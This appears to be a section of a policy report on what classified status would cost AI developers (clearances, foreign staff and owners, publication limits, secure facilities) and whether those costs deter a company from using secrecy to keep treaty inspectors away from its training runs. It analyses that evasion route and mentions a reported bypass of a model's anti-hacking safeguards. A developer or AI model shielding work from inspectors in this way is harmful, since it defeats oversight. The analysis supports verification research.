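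The four researchers, all military officers, mapped the process as a first-time applicant would experience it. The official guidance was spread over four websites and 18 guides. They proposed software called TurboFCL that would guide applicants through the process with plain questions. They also proposed grants, loans, more interim clearances and a way to appeal. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, adopted the software idea and hired two companies to build prototypes, which it planned to test in 2026. If the software works, it will remove some of the burden that now deters companies.

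Both studies support the view that classified status deters companies, but mostly small ones that wanted ordinary contracts. A leading AI developer can hire an experienced security officer and good lawyers, and would probably have a sponsor. A company trying to protect its main training run from inspection would also put up with far more paperwork than one hoping for a modest first contract.

### The total bill and who pays it

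The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that monitors government secrecy, estimated that classification cost contractors a total of about $1.5 billion in fiscal 2017. It doesn't seem to have published a comparable figure for any later year.

The Pentagon oversaw roughly 12,000 to 13,000 cleared facilities at that time, so the average was about $115,000 to $125,000 per facility. This figure is rough because other agencies oversaw a few of the facilities. Cleared facilities also differ enormously, from small consultancies whose staff read secrets only at government offices to factories that build missiles. A site that trained a large model under classification rules would cost many times the average. The estimate also leaves out delayed projects and researchers who took jobs elsewhere.

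Contractors pass part of the $1.5 billion on to the government. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the general rulebook for government purchasing, lets a company charge reasonable security costs to contracts where the government pays its expenses plus a fee. The company bills costs that serve a single contract, such as guards for one project, directly to that contract. It puts shared costs, such as the security officer's salary, into overhead, which it spreads across its business.

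How much a company recovers therefore depends on how it allocates its security costs. If a laboratory earns 2 per cent of its revenue from such contracts and spreads $10 million of security costs evenly over all its revenue, the government pays about $200,000. If it puts the same staff and equipment in a unit that does only defence work, the government may pay nearly all of the $10 million.

Many AI products sell at a fixed price, which has to cover the company's security costs. A competitor with lower costs might win the contract, though an agency that wants one of the best models may have little choice. If the government tightens the security requirements after the contract is signed, the standard contract clause entitles the company to a higher price.

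Reimbursement weakens the deterrent because C includes only what the company itself bears. If an agency were willing to sponsor the company, taxpayers could cover much of the cost of the secrecy that kept inspectors out. The company would still bear the delays, the management time and the loss of staff who refuse vetting, which it can't easily bill to the government. It would also bear the early costs alone if the contract never came, which is a serious risk for a start-up but a minor one for a company that the Pentagon already wants to work with.

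## Foreign staff and foreign investors

An AI laboratory can usually get an American researcher cleared after a few months, but it can hardly ever get a foreign researcher cleared, however much it is willing to pay. For a company that recruits worldwide, this may be the biggest drawback of classified status, because some of the people it most needs for a large training run may hold foreign passports. Foreign shareholders can also be an obstacle, since the government examines a company's owners before it grants a facility clearance.

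### Who counts as foreign

The National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require access to classified information. A non-citizen can get access only through a limited access authorization, which covers specified classified information. Officials can grant one if the person has unique or unusual skills, a particular government contract urgently needs those skills, and no American who has or could get a clearance is readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must also approve.

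The authorization never covers Top Secret information, intelligence information or Restricted Data, which is secret nuclear information. It also excludes anything that the United States has not approved for release to the person's country. A British engineer might therefore see a Secret document approved for release to Britain, but a Chinese engineer would see almost nothing, because officials would be very unlikely to approve the release of American military secrets to China. Americans can often start work on temporary eligibility, but non-citizens have to wait for the full investigation.

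These conditions don't suit someone who trains AI models, though they might suit a foreign specialist who has to read a few documents. When a training run fails, the fault may lie in the data, the code or the hardware, and the person looking for it may need to see all three. A permission that covered only specified information could easily prove too narrow partway through the search. If the training data included intelligence reports, no foreign employee could get permission to see them. A large laboratory that already employed hundreds of suitable Americans would also struggle to show that none was available.

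The rule depends on citizenship, not place of birth. A researcher from Shanghai who has become an American citizen can apply for any clearance, with a naturalisation certificate as proof of citizenship. But officials also consider foreign ties, so close relatives abroad may delay the application or cause it to be denied.

Permanent residents (green card holders) count as foreign no matter how long they have lived in the United States. This is stricter than export control law, which ordinarily treats them like citizens. Most can apply for citizenship after five years, so for them the rule means a delay. Employees on temporary visas face a longer wait because they must first become permanent residents, which can take many years.

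### How many researchers the rule would exclude

The best-known workforce figures don't measure citizenship. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That group includes naturalised citizens, who can get clearances, and Americans who took a degree abroad. Nearly all non-citizens were born abroad, so their share of these researchers must be lower than 70 per cent, perhaps a lot lower.

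The same article cites newer figures from the Global AI Talent Tracker, produced by MacroPolo, a think tank project on China's economy. Among researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38 per cent had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. The article also reports that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions, which seems high given how much Chinese universities and companies publish.

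These numbers cover conference authors around the world, many of them academics, so they are weak evidence about any one company's staff. But most people who take a first degree in China are Chinese citizens at the time, the group for whom a limited access authorization is least useful. If more of the field's talent comes from China, the citizenship rule keeps more of an AI company's potential staff off classified work than it would have five years ago, unless those researchers become US citizens.

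Company-level figures are not public, as Just Security points out. To estimate the cost for a particular laboratory, an outsider would need to know how many of its staff are citizens, permanent residents and visa holders, and how many of the permanent residents will soon qualify for citizenship. The non-citizens' roles would matter even more. A company whose staff are 30 per cent foreign might lose mostly salespeople, or half of the dozen people who know how to keep a very large training run stable.

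Suppose 200 people work on a laboratory's main training run and 80 of them are not citizens. If the run became classified, the laboratory would have to take those 80 off it and look for replacements among the same Americans its competitors want to hire. It could give the 80 other work, so their salaries would not be wasted. But its next model would probably be later or worse. If the company's revenue depends on having one of the best models, the lost revenue could far exceed the total cost of its security clearances.

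Companies worry about losing foreign staff. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it warned investors that changes to immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep qualified people. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also reports that TechNet, a trade association to which Anthropic, Google and Meta belong, had urged the government to withdraw a proposed fee of $103,265 on visa applications for skilled workers. Neither fact is strong evidence, because share prospectuses list risks exhaustively and trade associations oppose most fees. Still, classification is a stricter barrier than the visa fee, since a company cannot pay to make a foreign researcher eligible for a Top Secret project.

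A company would bear this cost in full only if its main training run became secret. If the government closed a whole data centre to inspectors because of one small defence job, foreign employees could keep working on the main run as long as the company kept them from seeing or overhearing the secret work.

### The June 2026 licence order

In June 2026 Anthropic had to keep its foreign staff off its newest models for about two weeks. It received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before the company exported Mythos 5 or Fable 5 or transferred either model to any foreign person in the world. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States and the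 company's own foreign employees.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its older models stayed available. The government was apparently concerned that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against its use for hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the company had refused to fix the problem, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

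On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Four days later the department withdrew the requirement for both models. The final letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), also covered "deemed exports", the legal term for releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore lawfully use Mythos 5 again after two weeks and Fable 5 after eighteen days.

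The second letter is the best evidence in this episode that the company depended on those employees. Officials let them back in while nearly all of Anthropic's customers were still waiting, which suggests that both sides thought the company could not properly run or repair Mythos 5 without them. The worldwide shutdown is weaker evidence, because Anthropic acted mainly over its customers' nationality. There seems to be no public estimate of how much research the company lost. Eighteen days is also short enough for people to fall back on older models, whereas a classified training programme could keep them away from the company's best work for years.

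The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* reported that other companies took the threat seriously. According to The State of AI's summary of that report, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that leading in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere. This suggests that OpenAI cared about keeping its foreign staff.

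The order was an export control, not a classification decision. It took the form of an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department regularly sends such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, since it covered every foreign national anywhere. The letter did not make the models secret, require clearances for the Americans who used them, or give anyone a reason to keep inspectors out. Anthropic therefore bore one of the main burdens of secrecy without the protection that a company gaming a treaty would want.

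The order was also much easier to undo than classification would have been. The Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 for all of Anthropic's foreign staff with one letter. If the model had been classified, officials would have had to consider a limited access authorization for each of those employees, and could not have granted any at Top Secret level.

A similar order could come again, because the June settlement applied only to those two models. The legal basis for such an order is uncertain, though. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

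### Barring foreign staff or vetting them

According to Just Security, The Information reported that administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees at all American laboratories from accessing frontier models, but the industry objected and the president's June order on AI did not include the ban.

Such a ban, though meant to protect American technology from foreign governments, could weaken one of the main deterrents to using secrecy to escape inspection. If the law had already removed foreign staff from frontier models, a company would not lose them by taking on secret work. It would have rebuilt its training team around Americans, most of whom could apply for clearances, so classifying its main training run would do it relatively little harm.

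Just Security argues for graduated vetting instead, with checks that depend on how much harm a person could do:

- Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists.
- Those who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about their travel, finances and contacts in countries of concern.
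- The few who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards would undergo the most rigorous vetting, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks much like those for a clearance.

The vetting would be part of a technology control plan, a document that sets out which employees may see export-controlled technology and under what conditions. Defence contractors and chipmakers have used such plans for decades. An AI laboratory would have to adapt them, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored in a file. The article therefore recommends logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses.

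The argument for this approach is that a blanket ban would drive researchers abroad, especially to China, which actively recruits them. That seems right, but the article offers no evidence on how reliably vetting identifies people who would pass on secrets. A researcher with a spotless record may still have parents in a country whose government is willing to threaten them. According to the article, some Chinese citizens would still need individual export licences even after vetting, and laboratories might have to keep them away from tests designed to draw out weapons information.

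There are also practical obstacles to vetting staff. California, where most frontier laboratories have their headquarters, gives job applicants a right to request a copy of any investigative report that an outside firm compiles on them. This makes it hard for a company to commission a counterintelligence check, because the person under suspicion could ask to see the report. The government could do some of the checking itself and send the laboratory only a recommendation. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued in early June, lists help with vetting among the things agencies may offer AI companies.

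Graduated vetting would do little to keep foreign staff in classified work, because the NISPOM applies a citizenship test before any review of conduct. A foreign researcher who had passed the strictest vetting would still have to leave a Top Secret project. A laboratory that could use vetting to keep its foreign staff on frontier models would therefore lose a great deal by classifying its main run, and the deterrent would stay strong.

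### Foreign owners

The government also asks whether foreigners have power over the company itself. A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest could direct its decisions in a way that exposes classified information or harms classified work. A large foreign lender or customer can have this influence, as well as an owner.

A company applying for a facility clearance fills in a questionnaire, Standard Form 328, about its foreign ownership and other foreign ties. If it answers yes to any question, officials decide whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) and how serious the risk is. They consider how much the foreign interest owns, whether a foreign government backs it, that country's record of spying on the United States, and how sensitive the classified information is. A company found to be under FOCI cannot get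 access to classified information until it has put acceptable safeguards in place.

The Code of Federal Regulations describes five main safeguards against foreign ownership. They become more demanding as the owner's power grows.

| Safeguard | Foreign owner's position | What the company and owner must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Cannot elect a director and has no right to a board seat | The board certifies each year that the owner has no access to secrets |
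| Security control agreement | Has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | At least one outside director must be a cleared US citizen |
| Special security agreement | Effectively owns or controls the company | The owner can have only a minority of board seats |
| Proxy agreement | Usually owns or controls the company | Cleared US citizens cast the owner's votes |
| Voting trust | Usually owns or controls the company | Cleared US citizens hold legal title to the owner's shares and vote them |

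A special security agreement lets the foreign owner keep a direct say in the business, but it can limit which secrets the company may see. The company normally can't have access to Top Secret information, or to certain other sensitive categories, until officials rule that this is consistent with national security. A proxy agreement or voting trust avoids that restriction because it leaves the owner with little more than the profits. The owner can still have a veto over a few fundamental decisions, such as selling the company or declaring bankruptcy.

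All of these safeguards except the board resolution require the company's board to have a permanent security committee, which meets officials at least once a year. The company must also have a technology control plan that keeps foreign staff and visitors away from information they are not allowed to see. Officials can demand separate computer networks and generally won't let the company share an address with its foreign parent. Some companies can avoid some of these requirements by formally excluding a parent company from classified information.

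Foreign influence that does not come from ownership can be harder to remove. The regulation's remedies include ending loan agreements with foreigners and reducing income from abroad. A shipbuilder that sells mostly to the US Navy could probably accept this, but an AI company that sells subscriptions worldwide would have to give up customers. Officials might accept a security committee or a separate defence unit instead.

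MITRE found that reviewing foreign influence over a company and agreeing on safeguards commonly takes 40 weeks or more. That is longer than the average Top Secret vetting case. The company cannot start secret work in the meantime, and if its ownership changes significantly while it waits, officials may ask for different safeguards. This could be a recurring nuisance for AI companies because they raise money so often.

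### Anthropic's sovereign investors

Anthropic shows how these rules might work in practice, because foreign governments own several of its investors. GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, co-led the company's May 2026 funding round (GIC, 2026). Temasek, another Singaporean state investor, and MGX of Abu Dhabi were among the significant investors in the same round. The Qatar Investment Authority also put in more money, according to Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

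These interests remained after Anthropic's shares began trading in November. GIC planned to stay invested, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic's largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). Fitzgerald's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026) counted MGX among the big winners from the sale.

An investor can own a valuable stake in Anthropic and have almost no say in who runs it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can elect a majority of its directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1 per cent of the votes for the other directors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), even Amazon and Google, whose projected stakes after the sale were 14.7 and 13.7 per cent of the shares, hold stock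 that generally carries no votes.

On these facts, none of the sovereign funds could elect a director through its shares, even if they all voted together. Unless one of them has a contractual right to a board seat, a board resolution would probably be enough. Anthropic's board would identify the foreign shareholders and their shares, formally declare that those shareholders could not access classified information, and repeat the assurance every year. Officials could still insist on more, since the investors are arms of foreign governments and the classified information might be very sensitive. If a fund did have a right to a seat, Anthropic would probably need a security control agreement, which would require it to appoint an outside director and set up a security committee. Neither the director nor the committee would cost much for a company worth well over a trillion dollars.

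Foreign investment therefore looks like a much smaller deterrent than foreign staff, at least for a company whose founders have kept voting control. It could be a serious obstacle for a start-up controlled by a foreign fund. The fund would have to hand its votes to Americans with no ties to it or accept limits on the company's access to classified information, and it might well prefer the company to stay out of classified work.

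Even with the 40-week wait, a company with a genuine defence contract could settle its ownership questions long before the first inspector arrived, because governments usually take years to negotiate an arms control agreement and bring it into force.

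## Limits on publication and product release

After a company has cleared its staff and settled questions about its owners, it still needs the government's permission to write about its classified work or sell the results. For an AI company that depends on worldwide sales of its models, this restriction could cost far more than the clearances.

### Permission to publish

The manual in the Code of Federal Regulations forbids contractors to disclose classified information to the public. It also requires them to submit unclassified information about a classified contract for government review before releasing it, whether in a research paper, a sales brochure or a report to shareholders. Each request must give the intended date and medium of release. Information developed after an approval needs a new one, so a laboratory that added an experiment to an approved conference paper would have to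 go back to the reviewers.

Unless the agency objects, the company can say without asking that it has won the contract, what the work is in general terms and whether it will hire people. It can usually give the contract's value too, but not if the figure would reveal the level of effort in a sensitive research area, and AI might well count as one. Even after officials declassify something, the company must ask again before publishing it.

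Researchers can present secret results at classified meetings. A government agency has to authorise the meeting, approve its location and announcements, and send any invitations to foreigners. Attendees need a clearance and a reason to be there, so researchers can impress only a small part of their field with their results.

Defence contracts can impose a broader limit, even when none of the work is classified. DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016) is a standard clause in the Pentagon's procurement rules. It forbids a contractor to release any unclassified information about the contract or a related programme outside the company, unless the information is already public or the contracting officer approves the release in writing. The contractor must ask at least ten business days ahead, but the clause sets no deadline for the answer. Subcontractors must apply through the main contractor,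 so an AI developer working under a weapons maker would need both the weapons maker and the Pentagon to cooperate.

The effect depends on what the contract covers. A developer loses little by staying quiet about a chatbot that summarises maintenance records. But if the contract covers the company's main training run, almost everything the company would normally say about its new model concerns the contract, including benchmark scores, safety tests and the launch announcement. The clause might even apply to releasing the weights.

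The clause exempts fundamental research, but the contracting officer must decide in writing that a project qualifies. The project must also involve no "covered defense information", which is roughly unclassified information that government rules still protect. The exemption is based on President Reagan's 1985 directive, which defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and product development. A university group studying why models make mistakes could qualify, but a company's flagship training run almost certainly could not, because the company already keeps its methods secret for commercial reasons.

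A company that already keeps its training methods secret for commercial reasons would lose little from limits on papers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing used. The limits would have more effect on such a company's marketing, and on the safety reports that customers and regulators expect.

### A lifelong duty of secrecy

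The non-disclosure agreement that cleared employees sign has no end date. They must keep the secrets even after they leave the industry, unless officials release them from the agreement in writing. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a second agreement, which requires them to submit anything they write that relates to that intelligence, including fiction, to the agency for review before they show it to anyone without access. The agency has up to 30 working days to respond.

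Courts have strictly enforced promises to submit writing for review before publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it. The government did not argue that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take all of his earnings from the book. Snepp had been a government employee in an unusual position of trust, so a contractor's engineer might not fare as badly.

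The duty of secrecy is awkward in a field where people change jobs often. An engineer who learns on a secret project how to stop a training run from failing will still know the method after moving to a competitor. If the project's classification guide lists the method as secret, the engineer is not allowed to use it in the new job, and the new employer may worry that its own model contains it. Some researchers will avoid classified work for this reason, or because they want to build a reputation by publishing. Nobody seems to have measured how many AI researchers would turn down a job for these reasons.

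The company may see an advantage in secrecy. Californian law does not let AI laboratories there stop departing staff from joining a competitor, but an employee who takes a classified method to a rival risks prison, a much stronger deterrent than a trade-secret lawsuit. Because secrecy helps a company keep its methods but makes recruitment harder, C should count only the net cost.

### Models trained on secrets

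If a laboratory trains a copy of its commercial model on intelligence reports, the copy probably becomes classified but the original does not. The manual lets contractors use classified information only for a lawful and authorised government purpose. Cleared people who need the copy for the contract may use it, but the laboratory's commercial customers and uncleared engineers may not.

A laboratory ordinarily guards its model's weights and sells only the model's answers. If it did this with a copy trained on classified data, a customer who asked the right question might receive a secret. Training a commercial model on the copy's answers could pass secrets to the new model. Officials would have to be confident that the copy contained no secrets before the laboratory could sell it, and no method can reliably list everything a large model has memorised.

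The laboratory cannot sell the copy freely even within the government, because it needs specific authorisation from the agency that controls the secrets before sharing them with another agency. A sale to an allied government would need a provision in the contract and written authorisation from the responsible agency. A subsidiary that built the copy could not pass it to a parent company that had no clearance.

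When the contract ends, the company can normally keep classified material for two years. To keep it longer, the company must give the agency a reason, such as that it owns the material as proprietary data or that the material would help its own research. If the agency refuses, the company must destroy the material unless officials have declassified it or want it back. The company could therefore lose a model it had spent months improving, though it would still have the original.

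It is less clear whether a company could release a model trained entirely on public data but on a computer approved for secret work. Officials generally treat files on such a computer as classified until someone has checked them, because secrets may have got in by accident. A reviewer can read a ten-page document before moving it to an ordinary computer, but cannot check the hundreds of billions of numbers in a model that way. The reviewer would have to rely on records of what went into the training, and a cautious one might refuse to release the model. A company that hoped to sell the model would want a written agreement on its release before training began.

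Classifying a specialised copy of a model would hardly affect most companies' revenue, but classifying a flagship model would severely hurt a company that depends on public sales. Its customers would have to stay on the previous model while competitors released better ones, and its product and sales teams would have nothing new to offer. Its researchers could not take public credit for its best work either. This is the strongest evidence for the claim that the costs of secrecy deter companies from using it to escape inspection, but it applies only if the company wants to sell the model it is hiding.

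### The cryptography pause of 2026

In autumn 2026 AI companies held back some of their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, passwords and private messages, because the government asked them to, though no official had classified it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the matter had been discussed privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

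The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes for the United States, asked the companies to stop their cryptography research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that all three had done so. Anthropic had been holding off since October, and Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

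On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models, including those they sell, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

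According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), Reuters reported the next day that the NSA was weighing further restrictions. People in the AI industry might need clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency might see any significant code-breaking results first. Companies might also have to limit how commercial users could use AI to find flaws in encryption. The NSA had shown the companies its proposals, but Reuters could not establish whether they would be binding or who would enforce them.

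According to one of the sources, classification might bar some foreign cryptographers from reading their own work. Officials cannot classify purely private work under the manual, so they would first have to change the rules or bring the work under government ownership or control, perhaps through a contract with the small team.

Anthropic had lost nearly two months of work to the pause, according to one source, and researchers were frustrated. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would carry on: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was right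 for the government to decide how companies do this work and who sees the results.

The companies accepted limits on research and publication without any known legal order, so they can evidently tolerate such limits in a narrow field. But they do not sell code-breaking, and security researchers commonly withhold a serious flaw until defenders have had time to fix it. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether the same companies would give up a product.

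It may be better evidence of how easily the companies could obtain a security exclusion. They found the weaknesses while testing models before release, so an ability that alarms the NSA can turn up in a model meant for ordinary customers. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, developers would have to give inspectors copies of such models on request. An official who thought a model could help China break American codes would have a genuine reason to refuse inspectors a copy, whatever the company's motives. That would raise p, the company's chance of getting and keeping its protection.

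### Earlier fights over private research

American officials have tried before to keep privately funded research secret. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret if a defence agency finds that publication would harm national security. The order applies even if the inventor used no government money or secrets. It lasts a year, but officials can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can claim compensation.

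In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a cipher device. A group of inventors in Seattle received one for a cheap voice scrambler. Both cases attracted publicity, and officials withdrew the orders within months. An AI company could avoid such an order by not applying for a patent, which is no hardship if it already protects its models by keeping them secret.

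Academic papers caused a separate dispute. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineers' society that publishing cryptography research could break arms export rules. The agency's director later sought a truce, and in 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Authors remained free to ignore the agency's advice, and public research on cryptography flourished.

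The first look that the NSA was considering in December 2026 resembles that arrangement, but the companies have more to lose than the professors did. They want government contracts, and Anthropic's two newest models had been under an export licence order only months earlier. The companies would therefore find it hard to refuse an NSA request, even one with no legal force.

### The classified review of new models

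A government review of frontier models, introduced in August 2026, also sounds like classification but restricts companies much less. It comes from the June order on AI and cybersecurity, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The order called for a classified test of hacking ability to help decide which models are "covered frontier models". Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the final decision belongs to the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, rather than to a civilian regulator.

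Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that a participating developer can give government evaluators access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The White House order requires protections for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property. The companies also reportedly won the freedom to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference. The review reportedly does not cover models whose weights anyone can download.

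On paper, the review cannot stop a sale. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The published order does not make the weights secret or require all of the developer's staff to hold clearances. A company that submits a model therefore avoids the main burdens of classified status, but it also gains no protection from inspectors.

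In practice the review may restrict more than that. Campus Technology notes that the government can use contracts, research funding and export controls to press developers to take part. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the review a "de facto" licensing system. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but does not name them or explain how it did so. If this is right, officials have already delayed or stopped products without classifying them.

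Outsiders cannot easily check the rules in the White House framework because they are unpublished. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner asked, among other things, whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could conflict with any treaty that lets foreign inspectors test unreleased models.

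### Models that companies keep for themselves

The main objection to treating these limits as a deterrent is that they affect a company only to the extent that it planned to publish or release its work. A company that never intended to release a model loses no sales when the government classifies the model, and it loses few papers if it already planned to keep the methods secret.

Leading AI companies have at least considered keeping models to themselves. In November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report in *Scoop* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than those they sold. People there were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought training should stop altogether.

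A debate among staff does not establish company policy. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some employees feared that executives would put profits first, which suggests that these employees expected the models to go on sale. The debate was about safety, so it is not evidence that anyone wanted to avoid inspection. Still, these are the models that inspectors would most want to see, and if the companies do hold them back for reasons unrelated to a treaty, secrecy will no longer cost them sales.

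A company can also profit from a model without selling it, by using it to write code, design the next model or solve problems for customers. Classification would restrict these uses too. An unreleased version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the company could announce the result publicly. If the model had been classified, staff could have used it only for authorised government purposes. They would probably have needed official approval to publish the proof, and most mathematicians who wanted to examine the model's work would have lacked clearance.

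Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies keep their most capable models internal while outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Classification would block much of that benefit too. The objection is therefore strongest for a model that the company neither sells nor uses to make anything it sells. A company would rarely spend billions of dollars on such a model unless the government was paying. If the company wants the model mainly to speed up its own research, classifying it could undermine that goal.

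A company might do better to seek secrecy for the training run but not for the finished model. A classification guide could in principle cover the training methods and the cluster's layout while leaving the company free to sell the model. The nuclear industry already works this way. Urenco's plant in New Mexico sells enriched uranium to ordinary power companies, although the design of its centrifuges is classified. An AI developer with a similar arrangement could keep most of its revenue. But it would need an agency that had a real interest in the training run and was willing to approve the model's release. Its foreign engineers would also still have to leave the run.

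## Government control of premises and computer systems

A laboratory that took on a secret training run would have to use a building and computers that officials had approved, and let officials return to check them. This means fitting out an office for a small defence team, but it could mean redesigning a data centre if the work runs on a company's main cluster.

### Rooms

A facility clearance does not by itself let a company store classified material on its premises. Some cleared companies store none. Their staff read classified documents at a government office or another contractor's site, so the company spends almost nothing on securing its own buildings.

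A company needs separate approval to store classified material. It can keep documents and drives in a government-approved safe or a vault built to a federal standard. Material that ordinary safeguards cannot adequately protect because of its size, nature or use goes in what the Code of Federal Regulations calls a "closed area". A hall of 50,000 AI chips running a classified job would probably have to be a closed area, because the chips could not be moved to a safe every evening. If the job were Top Secret, guards would normally have to reach the hall within 15 minutes of an alarm, or within five if the site had no other layers of protection.

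The most sensitive intelligence information requires a secure room, known as a SCIF. An accrediting official approves the security plan before construction starts and checks the finished room before anyone uses it. The walls must block sound, alarms must cover the room, and the builders must protect every duct and cable that passes through the walls. People who enter the room leave their phones outside.

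Most cost figures come from the firms that build these rooms. These firms quote roughly $300 to $1,000 or more a square foot, and say that it often takes a year or longer to get from design to accreditation. At those rates, a 5,000-square-foot office would cost $1.5 million to $5 million, or more if it needed shielding against electronic eavesdropping. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but the delay might be a nuisance.

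The delay is also hard to predict. MITRE found that accreditation times varied and that agencies did not consistently accept each other's approvals or share rooms. As a result, companies built duplicate rooms and started classified work late. MITRE recommended a register of accredited rooms, more shared government rooms, and fewer barriers to renting classified computing as a service. These changes would make classified work less expensive and quicker to start, which would weaken the deterrent to using secrecy to escape inspection.

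MITRE also found that companies often received classification guides after settling their designs and choosing their partners. An AI developer could therefore build a cluster and then learn that part of it had to be behind an alarmed wall.

A classified data centre costs far more than an office, but mainly because all large data centres are expensive. The National Security Agency's data centre in Utah cost about $1.5 billion and took roughly three years to build. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for government customers. That is about $38 billion a gigawatt, which is within the range of industry estimates at the time for ordinary AI data centres, about $35 billion to $60 billion. Amazon's total includes capacity for unclassified work, so the classified part may cost more per gigawatt than this average. Still, nothing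 in these figures suggests that secrecy multiplies the cost of a large cluster.

Converting an existing cluster for classified work could be harder than building a new one. Many AI developers rent their computing from cloud companies, which control the buildings and employ the technicians. The cloud company would also need a clearance and approved premises, and might not want to disrupt its other customers.

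### Computers

Officials must authorise each computer system before it processes classified information. The company writes a security plan that describes the system's hardware, software, connections and users, and how the company will control access and record what people do. It then tests those controls. An official reviews the results and can authorise the system, normally for no more than three years. The company must keep monitoring the system and get approval for significant changes.

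A training cluster changes constantly, as engineers replace failed chips and rewrite the software that coordinates them. If officials treated each change as significant, the training run would stall. A sensible plan would allow routine repairs in advance, but the company would need its reviewer to agree. The firms that MITRE consulted complained of conflicting interpretations of the same security framework, and of standard settings that did not account for how cloud systems work.

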